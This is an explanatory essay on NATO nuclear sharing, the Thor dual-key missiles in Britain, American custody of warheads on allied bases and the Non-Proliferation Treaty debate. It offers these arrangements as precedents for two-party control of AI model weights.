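# NATO nuclear sharing, dual-key missiles and permissive action links as precedents for shared control of AI

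## Background: American nuclear weapons with allied forces

Nuclear sharing is NATO's practice of basing American nuclear warheads in allied countries so that those countries' forces could deliver them in a war. It dates from the late 1950s, when the alliance had fewer conventional troops than it thought it needed against the Soviet Union, and it continues on a much smaller scale today. The host country provides the base, and usually also the aircraft or missile and the people who operate it. The United States provides the warhead and keeps control of it until the president permits its use. At first it did this with American guards and, for some missiles such as the Thors in Britain, a second key that an American officer had to turn. Later it added permissive action links (PALs), which are coded locks inside the weapon.

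In a February 2022 fact sheet, NATO describes nuclear sharing as sharing the deterrence mission and the political responsibility for it, and denies that it means sharing nuclear weapons. Whether the denial is right depends on whether "weapon" means only the warhead or also the aircraft or missile that carries it.

### Ownership, custody and release authority

A nuclear strike needs a warhead, a missile or aircraft to carry it, a crew, and an order to fire. A country with its own arsenal has all four, while nuclear sharing divides them among states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that Germany's Büchel air base, for example, holds 10 to 20 American B61 bombs. German crews would carry them in German Tornados or in the 35 American F-35s that Germany is buying. Both are dual-capable aircraft, which can carry conventional or nuclear weapons. The bombs stay in underground vaults, and according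 to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States keeps the codes that arm them.

Ownership of the aircraft or missile is the easiest fact to establish, but it is the least informative about control. A host country can buy a missile outright without gaining any right to its warhead. When a country hosts American bombs, its own pilots would not necessarily drop all of them. Italy has bombs at two bases, Ghedi and Aviano, but the nuclear-capable aircraft at Aviano are American F-16s, according to the newsletter walberque.

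Custody means physically possessing and guarding the warhead. In the late 1950s, NATO's military headquarters in Europe defined it as enough American control that anyone without authorisation would need "an act of force" to reach the weapon or information about it. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret Pentagon study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), records this wording and adds that nobody specified how much force. Host troops shared the guarding by protecting the storage site against enemy forces and saboteurs, while Americans controlled access to the weapons inside.

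Release authority is the power to permit a weapon's use, and for American warheads it rests with the president. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, traces this to Harry Truman, who in July 1948 told his defence chiefs that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and refused to hand the stockpile over to them. The president can authorise use in advance. On the day before John F. Kennedy's inauguration in 1961, an aide to President Eisenhower showed Kennedy a book of advance authorisations, written so that a surprise attack could not leave American forces without orders. Today, according to the alliance's fact sheet, a NATO nuclear mission needs approval from the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), where all members except France consult on nuclear policy, and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister.

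The United States had separated these powers at home before any ally was involved. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the bombs to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, although military crews would have to drop them. The services objected at once. In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the military's liaison committee, argued that forces could be ready at all times only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons". The director of the Los Alamos laboratory replied that the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. The armed forces did not gain custody of all the weapons at dispersed sites until 1959, or of the remainder until 1967. Even in January 1969, when National Guard units manned more than half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States, the guardsmen could not hold the nuclear warheads for their own missiles, because they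 were not Defense Department employees. A separate detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead, much as American custodians controlled the weapons at allied bases.

### Why allied crews and American warheads

The 1946 Act barred the United States from sharing atomic secrets with its allies, including Britain, a partner in the wartime bomb project. This became a problem as American and NATO strategy came to depend on nuclear weapons, because allied armies could hardly prepare for a nuclear war while American law kept them ignorant of the weapons. In 1953 the Eisenhower administration adopted a policy of responding with nuclear weapons to all but the most minor aggression, largely to save money and manpower. Late in 1954 it decided to make nuclear weapons available to NATO forces, to make up for the conventional troops the alliance had planned but failed to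 raise. By 1956 NATO had a strategy under which its commander was to count on tactical nuclear weapons from the start of a war.

Congress loosened the law in two steps. The 1954 amendment, which rewrote the Act, allowed the Defense Department to give allies the atomic information they needed for planning, training and defence against nuclear attack, but still barred any foreign government from possessing an American atomic weapon. The Pentagon history also singles out a "somewhat obscure" change in how the law defined an atomic weapon, which apparently let officials treat a warhead separately from the missile that carried it. Much of nuclear sharing depends on this distinction, because it allowed the United States to transfer a missile to an ally and keep the warhead.

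The second step followed the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, which implied that Soviet rockets could also reach American cities. NATO's heads of government met in Paris that December to decide on a response. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had disclosed in July that Washington was studying a transfer of the European stockpile to NATO itself, but in Paris he made a narrower offer. The United States would place warheads in Europe, keep custody of them, and release them to NATO's supreme commander for use by nuclear-capable forces if hostilities broke out. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, accepted and announced stocks of warheads "readily available for the defense of the Allies in case of need".

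The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had already divided the responsibilities. The United States would supply the custodians and technicians, and host countries would provide the storage sites, their outer security, and housing for the Americans. Each year the United States would allot a number of weapons to its commander in Europe, and NATO's supreme commander would divide them among planned strikes, regional campaigns and a reserve. The same American general held both posts, so the procedure was formally an alliance one but followed an American chain of command throughout. As NATO commander, the general would receive the order to use the weapons, and then, as American commander, would direct the custodial units to hand them over to allied crews.

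The 1958 amendments let allies receive the non-nuclear parts of weapons and more of the design information that training required. Congress confined the closest cooperation to countries that had already made "substantial progress" in building atomic weapons, which in practice meant Britain. Some scientists and pacifist groups opposed the bill because they feared it would help a fourth country build the bomb. Defence officials answered that no complete weapon or nuclear component would leave American custody. Congress also lengthened its review of military cooperation agreements from 30 to 60 days and gave itself the power to block them.

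Nuclear sharing gave the United States crews and launch sites close to the Soviet Union, and gave the allies a role in operating the weapons their defence now depended on. NATO still argues that the arrangement helps prevent further proliferation in Europe, since an ally with a share in American weapons has less reason to build its own.

### The agreements between supplier and host

Before American warheads could support an ally's forces, the two countries needed three kinds of agreement. A fourth instrument, the programme of cooperation, linked these agreements on the American side.

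| Instrument | Who concluded or approved it | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement for cooperation | The two governments, subject to review by Congress | Transfer of secret atomic information and certain equipment |
| Stockpile agreement | The two governments | Bringing in, storing and using warheads for the host's forces, including costs, custody, security and release |
| Technical arrangement | The matching armed services, such as the two air forces | Operating procedures, maintenance, housing, roads, communications, and each side's tasks between storage and target |
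| Programme of cooperation | The US president, in principle | The whole package of information, delivery vehicles and warheads for one ally |

Separate agreements covered the storage of weapons for American forces stationed in the country. In every case the president also had to authorise the movement of warheads abroad.

This order came late. In 1947 the heads of the British and American air forces agreed orally to build storage for atomic weapons in Britain, and Winston Churchill, once he was prime minister again, also gave his approval orally. In early 1961 a congressional subcommittee reported, with some anger, that most nuclear cooperation in Europe took place under arrangements that Congress had no right to review. It had found stockpile agreements in force with countries that had no agreement for cooperation.

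In May 1961 President Kennedy halted further deliveries of warheads for allied forces while officials reviewed NATO strategy. By the following March the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatrick, was warning that withholding warheads from systems the United States had already promised to support would be extremely disruptive to the alliance. The United States had always had the formal power to refuse, but its earlier commitments had made that power hard to use. Kennedy let deliveries resume in April 1962, on conditions that included urgent work on PALs. A directive that October noted that it was difficult to stop short of supplying warheads once the United States had trained an ally's crews or transferred the missiles. The Pentagon would therefore have to bring the whole programme to the president before taking either step. Approval would be in principle only, and the warheads would need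 a separate decision.

### How many weapons, then and now

The total American stockpile grew from 2,280 weapons in mid-1955 to 12,305 in mid-1959, according to the Pentagon history. Several thousand were in NATO Europe by 1962, some for American units and some for allied ones, though censors blacked out the exact European totals in the released copy. The number in Europe peaked at about 7,300 in 1971, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It fell most steeply in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which the Council on Foreign Relations attributes to arms control agreements and the end of the rivalry with the Soviet Union.

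The remaining American nuclear arsenal in Europe is small and consists entirely of B61 bombs. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 100 were at European bases as of February 2026. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), since updated for 2026, gives a range of 100 to 120. Governments do not publish the figure, so these are outside estimates based on official documents, satellite images and conversations with officials.

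Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey are the five established hosts of American nuclear bombs. All five operate dual-capable aircraft, although Turkey has only a reserve role, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe* (2026). Britain may have become a sixth host. In July, n-tv's *Rutte* (2026) raised the possibility that American bombs are at the Lakenheath air base. Kurier's *Abschreckung gegen Russland* (2026) reported NATO plans that could soon raise the total number of bombs well above 100.

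### Veto and assured access

A veto is the power to prevent the use of a shared thing, and assured access is the ability to use it even when the other party objects. The American and German governments each have a veto over a German nuclear mission from Büchel, but neither has assured access to one. If Germany wanted to drop one of the bombs kept there and the American president refused, Germany would not get the codes and could not use the bomb. If the president wanted a German aircraft to drop it and the German government refused, the aircraft would stay on the ground.

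A party has a veto when its consent is necessary for use, and assured access when its own decision is sufficient. So if one party has a complete veto, the other cannot have assured access to the same weapon, whatever lock is fitted to it. A supplier can try to persuade its host that it would consent in time, but the host would still depend on that consent. This tension was present in Paris in 1957, when the allies heard that the warheads would be "readily available" and also that they would stay in American custody.

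The United States and Germany can each veto the use of shared nuclear weapons, but Germany depends more on the other's consent. If Germany refused, the United States would still have many other ways to strike a target, since Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 1,770 deployed warheads in all. Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own to use if the United States refused.

### Why the arrangements interest writers on AI

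Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. They are stored as files, and anyone who can copy the files and has the software and computers to run them can use the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access over the internet can cut off any customer, including a foreign government that has come to depend on the service. If it hands over an ordinary copy, the customer gains assured access and the company loses that power. Writers on AI governance cite nuclear sharing because the United States spent decades working between those two positions, placing nuclear weapons on allies' territory while keeping the power to stop their use. Some propose comparable two-party controls for models. Unlike a seized warhead, however, a stolen copy of a model's weights can be duplicated any number of times.

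## Dividing the launch between two governments: the Thor missiles in Britain

Thor was an American ballistic missile with a range of 1,500 nautical miles. It could reach deep into the Soviet Union from England, but not from the United States. Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated 60 Thors, each with a 1.44-megaton American warhead, under an arrangement codenamed Project Emily. Launching a missile required two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American officer.

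### The Bermuda offer

The US Air Force originally meant to run the missiles itself. Its 1956 plan, according to the Federation of American Scientists, would have put 120 Thors at three American bases in Britain. British ministers disliked having American crews, which would have been hard to defend at home. In March 1957 President Eisenhower and the new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, met in Bermuda and agreed in principle that British forces would have the missiles. Both leaders wanted to mend relations after the Suez crisis of the previous autumn, when Washington had opposed the British and French attack on Egypt. Twigge and Scott, in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, describe Thor as a useful way to do this, although the Air Ministry doubted the missile and feared that it would endanger Britain's own missile, Blue Streak.

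American law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads, so Macmillan had to explain to Parliament who would decide on a launch. On 1 April 1957 the Labour-linked *Daily Herald* asked whether the president would decide when to fire the missiles and at whom. According to Hansard (1957), Macmillan answered that Britain would own the rockets and only British troops could fire them, while the Americans would have "a negative control" through the warhead. He said it was "absolutely untrue" that the president would decide instead of the British government.

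Macmillan was right that the president could not order a launch by himself. But Britain had only negative control, the power to veto a launch, and would need American consent to fire. When Macmillan conceded that the decision would be "a matter for the two Governments" while Britain relied on American warheads, an MP called out that the *Herald* was right. Another called it an "intense humiliation" to accept a weapon from an ally who would not trust Britain with the ammunition.

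Macmillan's better argument compared Thor with the American bombers already in Britain. Those were American aircraft with American crews and American bombs, and Britain's veto over them depended on an American promise not to use them without its consent. With Thor, Britain would own the rocket and RAF crews would fire it, so its veto would depend on what those crews did.

### Negotiating the agreement

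The negotiations took another eleven months. Labour was attacking the government over how much it knew about American nuclear operations in Britain and how far it controlled them. In response, according to Twigge and Scott, the British asked for a paragraph "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". The request covered only further missiles that might go to American bases after the RAF had received its four squadrons (the planners' term for groups of 15 missiles), so the phrase did not describe the whole arrangement. Britain already had physical control over the RAF's Thors through the RAF crews. A draft technical agreement of late January 1958 then set out, for the first time, a two-key procedure that gave each side physical control over a launch.

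The Americans also insisted that the agreement mention Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. The reference would make it more awkward for Britain to refuse a launch if the Soviet Union attacked another ally. Macmillan accepted it, but just before the planned signing he wrote to Eisenhower asking him to change the wording around it and to drop two provisions. One would have kept the agreement in force indefinitely, and the other would have let American airmen man the first squadron if British training ran late.

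The two governments signed the agreement on 22 February 1958, and ministers presented it to Parliament as Command Paper 366. Under the terms printed in the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain would take ownership of the missiles once it could man and operate them. Launching them would be "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments", taking into account the circumstances at the time and Article 5. The warheads would stay in "full United States ownership, custody and control". The agreement would run for at least five years, after which either side could end it on six months' notice. It does not mention keys, which were part of the technical arrangements between the two air forces.

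Two days later the defence minister, Duncan Sandys, told the Commons that a launch would need "a joint positive decision of both Governments", stressing that he meant governments, not military commanders. The United States would pay for the missiles and the training, and Britain would spend about £10 million, mainly on the sites. According to Hansard (1958), Labour's George Brown objected that Britain would have a good deal less control over Thor than over its V-bombers, which did much the same job. He also asked whether £10 million was the limit of Britain's "investment in American obsolescence".

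### From the order to the launch

Sandys would not tell Parliament how the two governments would reach a joint decision. Officials settled the procedure in secret that June. The US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958) provides for the two leaders to speak with each other personally. A British *Aide Memoire* on the procedures warned that radar might give them as little as 40 minutes to decide. A Thor took about 15 minutes to launch, so if the countdown had to fit into the same 40 minutes, the leaders would have had about 25.

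Once the two governments agreed to launch, each would send its own coded order. The British order would go through RAF Bomber Command headquarters. The American order would go through Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bomber force, and its 7th Air Division in England. Both would arrive at the launch site, where an RAF launch control officer and an American authentication officer worked in the same crew. Twenty RAF squadrons, each with three missiles, were spread over four main bases and 16 satellite sites in eastern England and the Midlands.

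Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* sets out the five phases of the countdown in order.

| Phase | What happened | American act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The RAF officer turned his key to "Start"; the system checked the equipment and target data and aligned the guidance | None |
| 2 | The shelter rolled back and the missile rose upright | None |
| 3 | Kerosene fuel and liquid oxygen flowed into the missile | None |
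| 4 | The missile switched to its own power and the system checked the target again | The American officer turned his key from "Peace" to "War", arming the warhead |
| 5 | The oxygen tank was topped up, the tanks were pressurised and the engines started | None |

A former launch control officer quoted by Twigge and Scott says the keys were turned in the fifth phase. On either account, the American officer acted only after fuelling. The RAF crew could take a missile from its shelter to within about three minutes of lift-off without any American action. They could hold it there for only about two hours before the liquid oxygen began to freeze components, and the missile then needed six hours to recover. The kerosene was a greater obstacle because nobody in Britain could fully clean a missile's fuel system once it had held kerosene, so crews diverted the fuel into a tanker during practice countdowns.

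Britain's veto was more secure than the American one. The RAF officer could block a launch by leaving his key alone, and the American officer had no crew of his own to take over. Twigge and Scott call it "virtually inconceivable" that the Americans could have overridden a British refusal. But if the United States refused, the British still had the missile, the site and most of the people on it. Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed the missiles themselves. John Boyes, writing in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 42* (2008), finds it hard to see how the United States could realistically have stopped a British launch.

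The American lock failed in 1960, when an RAF launch control officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the keyway. American airmen and engineers from Douglas, the manufacturer, then corrected the fault in all the missiles. One former RAF officer recalled that devising ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses. The United States never fitted Thor with permissive action links.

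Under the original plan, the Americans would have protected their veto more strongly by storing the warheads apart from the missiles and bringing them out only in a crisis. Making the force ready would have taken 57 hours from a central store at Lakenheath or 24 hours from stores at the main bases, compared with 15 minutes if the warheads were already fitted. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and an American senator, Stuart Symington, threatened to complain to Congress about the delay. In May 1960 the two governments decided to fit the warheads so that the missiles could be ready sooner. A letter to the American secretary of state that month pointed out that, with the warheads fitted, "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys".

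### How the British received Thor

Thor had critics inside and outside the RAF. Sir Harry Broadhurst, the head of Bomber Command, wrote in 1959 that it was of doubtful operational value. He thought Britain could use it only after deterrence had failed and the country had been hit. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in early 1958, knew where the missiles were going and advertised rallies at the sites. Labour held that Thor was a first-strike weapon because it stood above ground at fixed sites, where an enemy could destroy it before launch.

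Time magazine described two pictures in the London and Paris newspapers that were meant to reassure readers that nobody could launch a Thor casually. One showed an American major with the keys hanging from his neck, and the other showed the switch marked "War" and "Peace". The pictures startled readers and drew attention to the American officer, whose part in the launch Macmillan's critics objected to.

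### October 1962

The arrangement came under pressure in October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. By Saturday 27 October an American attack on them seemed close. That morning Macmillan told the chief of the air staff that he wanted Bomber Command to be ready, but without visible preparations. Woolven, in *Selected Chronology of the RAF and the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes an official who worked for the air chief and remembered the guidance as "Nothing overt, please". At one o'clock Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, Broadhurst's successor at Bomber Command, ordered a precautionary alert, which he had the authority to do without asking a minister.

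About 39 Thors were normally on standby. Within hours, 59 of the 60 were ready to launch in about 15 minutes, and the other was a training missile. Cross apparently readied them without consulting the Americans. American officers at the sites must have known, but Twigge and Scott cite earlier research that found no sign that senior people in Washington did. Cross later said that he had tried to phone Strategic Air Command throughout the crisis and couldn't reach anyone. The United States could veto a launch because it held one of the keys, but that gave it no control over whether the missiles were made ready.

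Historians disagree about how far the preparations went. Boyes found no evidence in the squadron records that any missile entered the countdown. Scott, in *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports evidence that crews raised some missiles upright and held them about eight minutes from launch. Upright Thors were visible from public roads, so a Soviet observer could have taken them as preparation for an attack.

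The American officers normally locked their keys in a safe. During the crisis they wore them round their necks, as their RAF counterparts did, so the American key was at the console for the whole shift. Some of the Americans believed they had carried guns, but RAF officers disputed this and remembered the Americans relying on the RAF police for protection. If the RAF officers were right, the American veto over each squadron's missiles depended on one unarmed man under British guard.

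Britain's veto was physically secure, but it covered only the missiles in Britain. It gave Macmillan no power over an American attack on Cuba, which could have started a war that reached Britain anyway. President Kennedy had promised to speak to Macmillan before doing anything drastic, but Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, warned that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted".

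Macmillan considered using the Thors in diplomacy. On 26 October he asked Kennedy whether it would help the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, save face if Britain immobilised the missiles under United Nations supervision while the two sides negotiated. Kennedy said he would put the idea "into the machinery", and his adviser McGeorge Bundy later told London that the time was not yet right. Britain owned the missiles, and its crews could have stood them down without American help. But Caccia feared that an independent move would make Britain look as if it "wanted to chicken out" and do lasting damage to relations with Washington. Britain therefore left the missiles on alert and waited for American approval, which never came.

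The British government had already announced Thor's withdrawal in August 1962, two months before the crisis. That May, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told Britain that American support would end after October 1964. Britain owned the missiles, but every spare part came from the United States. Peter Thorneycroft, who became defence minister that summer, judged Thor expensive, unsuited to striking back after an attack, and "not part of our independent contribution to the deterrent". The last Thors left service a year after the announcement.

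### The arithmetic of two consents

Requiring a second government's consent makes both mistaken and justified launches less likely. Suppose each government would approve a justified launch with probability 0.9 and a mistaken one with probability 0.05. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the two governments decide independently, the probability that both approve is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for a justified launch and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 for a mistaken one.

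Requiring two governments to agree, rather than letting one decide alone, cuts the risk of a mistaken launch from 5% to 0.25% but raises the chance of failing to make a justified launch from 10% to 19%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each error would be and how often each situation would arise. The second key is worth more if false alarms are much more common than real attacks.

But allies do not decide independently. Let *p* be each government's chance of approving and *r* the correlation between their decisions, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they always match. The chance that both approve is then *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

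| Correlation between the decisions | Both approve a justified use | Both approve a mistaken use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, the two governments are about ten times as likely to both approve a mistaken use as they would be if they decided independently, while the chance that both approve a justified use rises only from 0.81 to 0.855. When one government makes the mistake, the chance that the other makes it too is more than 50%, compared with 5% if they decide independently. With perfect correlation, the second key gives no extra protection against errors of judgment, although it can still stop a rogue crew or a forged order.

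The Thor procedures made the two governments' judgments likely to be correlated to some degree. Under the June 1958 report, the United States would send British intelligence its warnings of a coming attack along with its assessment of them, and the two leaders would talk before deciding. This would help them agree quickly during a real attack, but during a false alarm it could pass one side's mistake to the other. The separate channels for sending orders would not have helped, because they came into use only after the leaders had decided. To catch a shared mistake, the two governments would have needed warning systems or analysts independent of each other.

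### Cruise missiles without a second key

In November 1983 American ground-launched cruise missiles began to arrive at Greenham Common, an air base in Berkshire. This time Britain had no key, and the United States owned both the missiles and the warheads and supplied the crews. Britain's say came from the same understanding that had covered American bombers when Macmillan was prime minister, under which the use of American bases in an emergency was a matter for joint decision.

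Ministers said that Britain could have had a dual key if it had bought the missiles and provided the crews. The United States had paid for the Thor missiles, so a key would now have cost Britain far more. Margaret Thatcher's government decided against a dual key and relied on the joint-decision understanding, which she and President Reagan had reviewed. In May 1983 she told Parliament that under these arrangements no nuclear weapon would be launched from British territory without the British prime minister's agreement.

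The promise covered the same decision as a key would have, but a failure would have had different effects. A Thor stayed on the ground unless an RAF officer acted, while a cruise missile would stay on the ground after a British refusal only if the American government kept its word and its crews received the right orders. In the example above, suppose there were one chance in ten that the Americans would go ahead despite a British refusal. If the two governments' decisions were independent, the chance of a mistaken launch would rise from 0.0025 to 0.00725, nearly three times as high but still well below the 0.05 for a single government acting alone.

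Opinion polls in 1983 found that large majorities of the British public wanted dual control. Supporters of NATO and nuclear deterrence, including the Social Democratic Party, also called for a British key.

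## Keeping custody of a weapon on a host's base

Thor had a launch console where two officers could each turn a key, but most of the American weapons meant for allied forces were bombs, artillery shells and short-range rockets. The United States relied on custody to control these. An American detachment lived at the host's base, kept the warheads in guarded bunkers called igloos, and handed them over only when their release was authorized. Until coded locks arrived in the 1960s, an allied unit that wanted a usable nuclear weapon needed only to get past these soldiers and obtain any parts they had held back.

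### From the igloo to the runway

The procedure was strictest for ground weapons such as the Honest John rocket and the 8-inch howitzer, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The warheads normally stayed in storage, away from the rockets and guns. In an alert, troops could fit them only if the American theatre commander agreed. Even then, the custodian kept either the nuclear capsule or an arming plug and inserted it only after authenticating the order to fire. The weapon could not detonate without that part, so an ally who overpowered the guards before it was inserted would have captured a weapon that did not work.

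All this could take hours, but air forces expected to have only minutes. In January 1960 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, put allied strike squadrons on Quick Reaction Alert. In each squadron he thought capable, two aircraft carrying complete American bombs stood ready to leave within 15 minutes. An American custodian had to keep the bombs under his control until release. The Pentagon wanted custodians to hold back an essential part of each bomb wherever readiness allowed, but it set no minimum standard for quick-reaction forces and let commanders propose their own arrangements.

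Jupiter, an American ballistic missile with a range of 1,500 miles, also stood ready with its warhead fitted. Bernstein writes in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that most NATO governments refused it, many for fear of antagonising the Soviet Union or inflaming opposition at home. Only Italy and Turkey accepted. According to the technical history *Jupiter (SM-78/PGM-19A)*, the deployment of three squadrons began in July 1960. Turkey would own its 15 missiles, while the United States owned the warheads.

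Removing a vital part from a Jupiter would have slowed the launch and might have made the missile less safe, so American custody depended, as with Thor, on the agreement with the host and on an American officer's launch key. The key blocked a launch from the console, but it would not have stopped host troops from taking the warhead off the missile and driving away with it. This makes doubtful the Pentagon officials' argument that the power to stop a launch amounted to full possession of the warhead.

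Some American officials had opposed the deployment from the start. In early 1959 Henry Owen of the State Department's policy planning staff warned that the missiles "could not easily be recalled if an irresponsible Turkish government came to power", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). He also feared that Turkey might fire them in haste or by mistake. In 1961 the under secretary of state, Chester Bowles, asked Robert McNamara to make sure Turkey could not use the missiles without American cooperation. McNamara replied that the Pentagon was applying "the best feasible methods of control".

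During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy also worried about the Americans at the missile sites. If the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might strike the Jupiters in reply, and he did not want anyone to fire them without Washington's knowledge, so he asked for a new order forbidding it. The Joint Chiefs objected that existing instructions already covered the point and that repeating them would compromise them, according to the History News Network. An American key protected the president against a host acting alone, but not against an American officer who joined the host in firing. The Air Force dismantled the missiles in April 1963 under a secret deal with Moscow, described in National Security Archive (2023) documents.

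### The 1960 inspection

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the American nuclear programme for Congress. By early 1960 its leaders disagreed with the Pentagon, and with each other, about whether the United States kept custody of the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Senator Clinton Anderson held that loading an American bomb on an allied aircraft gave the ally joint possession. Representative Chet Holifield thought the arrangement on the ground was almost as good as "a soldier guarding an igloo", but that the United States lost custody once the aircraft took off. The State and Defense Departments maintained that the United States kept custody throughout.

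That November and December, members of the committee visited 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with them, later recalled seeing allied fighter-bombers loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single young American with a rifle. In its report, completed early in 1961, the committee called for at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, whatever protection the host provided. Holifield also complained that the Jupiter bases in Italy had too few custodians.

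The members regarded custody as "fictional", according to an appraisal by the State Department's Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961). They wanted the Pentagon to protect the Italian Jupiters from sabotage, cancel the Turkish sites in favour of submarine-launched Polaris missiles, and fit a permissive action link to every weapon in NATO Europe. If the alert was to continue, they wanted the administration to ask Congress openly to change the law.

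Turkey worried them most. Its army had overthrown the government in May 1960, and the committee's staff told State Department officials that Norstad had twice come close to ordering all the weapons out. Norstad denied this, saying that officers had only made a routine check that the evacuation plans were up to date. The staff feared that the leaders of a future coup might seize a poorly protected weapon and use it to threaten their rivals. They also said that a Turkish general at a cocktail party had criticised NATO for being defensive and wanted it to launch a pre-emptive war.

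In documents from the period, published by the National Security Archive, American officials named two dangers, "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". A host government that wanted a weapon could bring a battalion and would have days to work on it. To stop it, the United States would need enough guards to make seizure an open attack on the United States, and a way to remove or disable the weapon before the guards lost. A disturbed pilot or technician would act alone and within minutes, but he would already be inside the fence. A missing arming plug would almost certainly stop him. A single sentry might also stop him, but the sentry could himself be the disturbed man.

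### Kennedy's question and Italy's demand

On 23 February 1961 Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs that he was reading Holifield's report. He asked whether control of nuclear weapons "actually conformed to law", according to the Department of the Navy's *Debrief of President's Meeting with JCS on 23 Feb 1961* (1961). The Atomic Energy Act barred foreign governments from possessing an American atomic weapon, but it did not use the word "custody". John Foster Dulles had apparently introduced the term in Paris in 1957, and the committee objected that the Pentagon had since used it instead of "possession" to allow looser arrangements.

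Kennedy also asked what authority the president had. General Maxwell Taylor gave the executive branch's agreed view in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21*. In peacetime, a president could transfer nuclear weapons to allies only by treaty or by an executive agreement that both houses of Congress had approved. The legality of the alert therefore depended on whether arming an allied aircraft counted as a transfer when an American stood beside it.

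Anderson had proposed legislation to allow joint possession if Congress approved. The Eisenhower administration opposed any such bill because it would limit American freedom of action. Kennedy did not end the practice, and on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, he issued a directive that allowed weapons to be loaded on NATO alert aircraft.

The Italian government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, according to the same National Security Archive documents. Washington told its embassy in Rome not to offer wording from the Jupiter agreement for the general stockpile agreement, and to try to dissuade the Italians if they proposed it. American custody could not meet Italy's demand, because it restrained only Italy. The Italian government could keep its own pilots on the ground, but it had no physical means of stopping American units on Italian soil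 from using American weapons.

In Washington, meanwhile, Holifield was trying to delay the agreement for cooperation that would let Italy receive secret atomic information. He thought the country was politically unstable and its Jupiter bases were exposed. Eisenhower sent the agreement to Congress anyway on 17 January 1961, three days before leaving office, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later held a public hearing on it.

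### Custody and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the argument over custody international. Article I forbids nuclear states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and Article II forbids non-nuclear states to receive either. The five established hosts all belong to the treaty as non-nuclear states, so keeping American bombs at their bases is lawful only if it involves no transfer.

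In April 1967, the United States told its allies how it interpreted the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty. It took "nuclear weapons" to mean bombs and warheads, so the treaty did not restrict the transfer of aircraft or missiles. It also held that it could base warheads on allied territory, because it would keep control of them until a decision to go to war, and from then on the treaty "would no longer be controlling".

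The last clause matters because, if nuclear sharing were ever used, an allied pilot would fly away with an American bomb. The United States comes close to admitting that this would be a transfer, but argues that it wouldn't breach the treaty because the treaty would have lapsed. But the treaty has no wartime exception, and a state that wants to withdraw must give three months' notice. The American answer also doesn't specify how large a war would have to be. Its defenders can reply that a treaty meant to prevent nuclear war serves little purpose once one has begun. That argument is more persuasive for a general nuclear war than for a conventional conflict in which NATO was considering a single nuclear strike.

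Colangelo (2025), in *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law*, concludes that the arrangements are legal but finds weaknesses in the usual defence. A host that can veto a launch seems to have some control over the weapon. The standard reply is that the veto comes from the host's sovereignty over its territory. Colangelo calls this reply "rather anemic" because states can sign such rights away. He also raises the possibility that the allied pilot who drops the bomb has ultimate control of it.

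Colangelo bases his case on the negotiations. Under the Vienna Convention, which sets out how to interpret treaties, a word can carry a special meaning if the parties intended one. The Americans showed Moscow their interpretations. The Soviet side was not "enthusiastic" about some of them, but accepted that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit, and did not dispute the interpretations in public. This is good evidence of what the two main drafters meant by "transfer" and "control", but weaker evidence of what the many other signatories meant, since they had no part in those conversations. Colangelo, however, gives the drafters' views the most weight.

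Other members began to object in the 1990s. At the 1995 review conference Mexico asked how nuclear sharing complied with the treaty, and in 1997 South Africa complained that NATO's expansion would bring more non-nuclear states into nuclear training and planning. In 2015 Russia said that NATO violated both articles when it trained servicemen from non-nuclear states to use nuclear weapons. This criticism applies even if no one gets past the American guards, because the training takes place in peacetime with the bombs still in their vaults.

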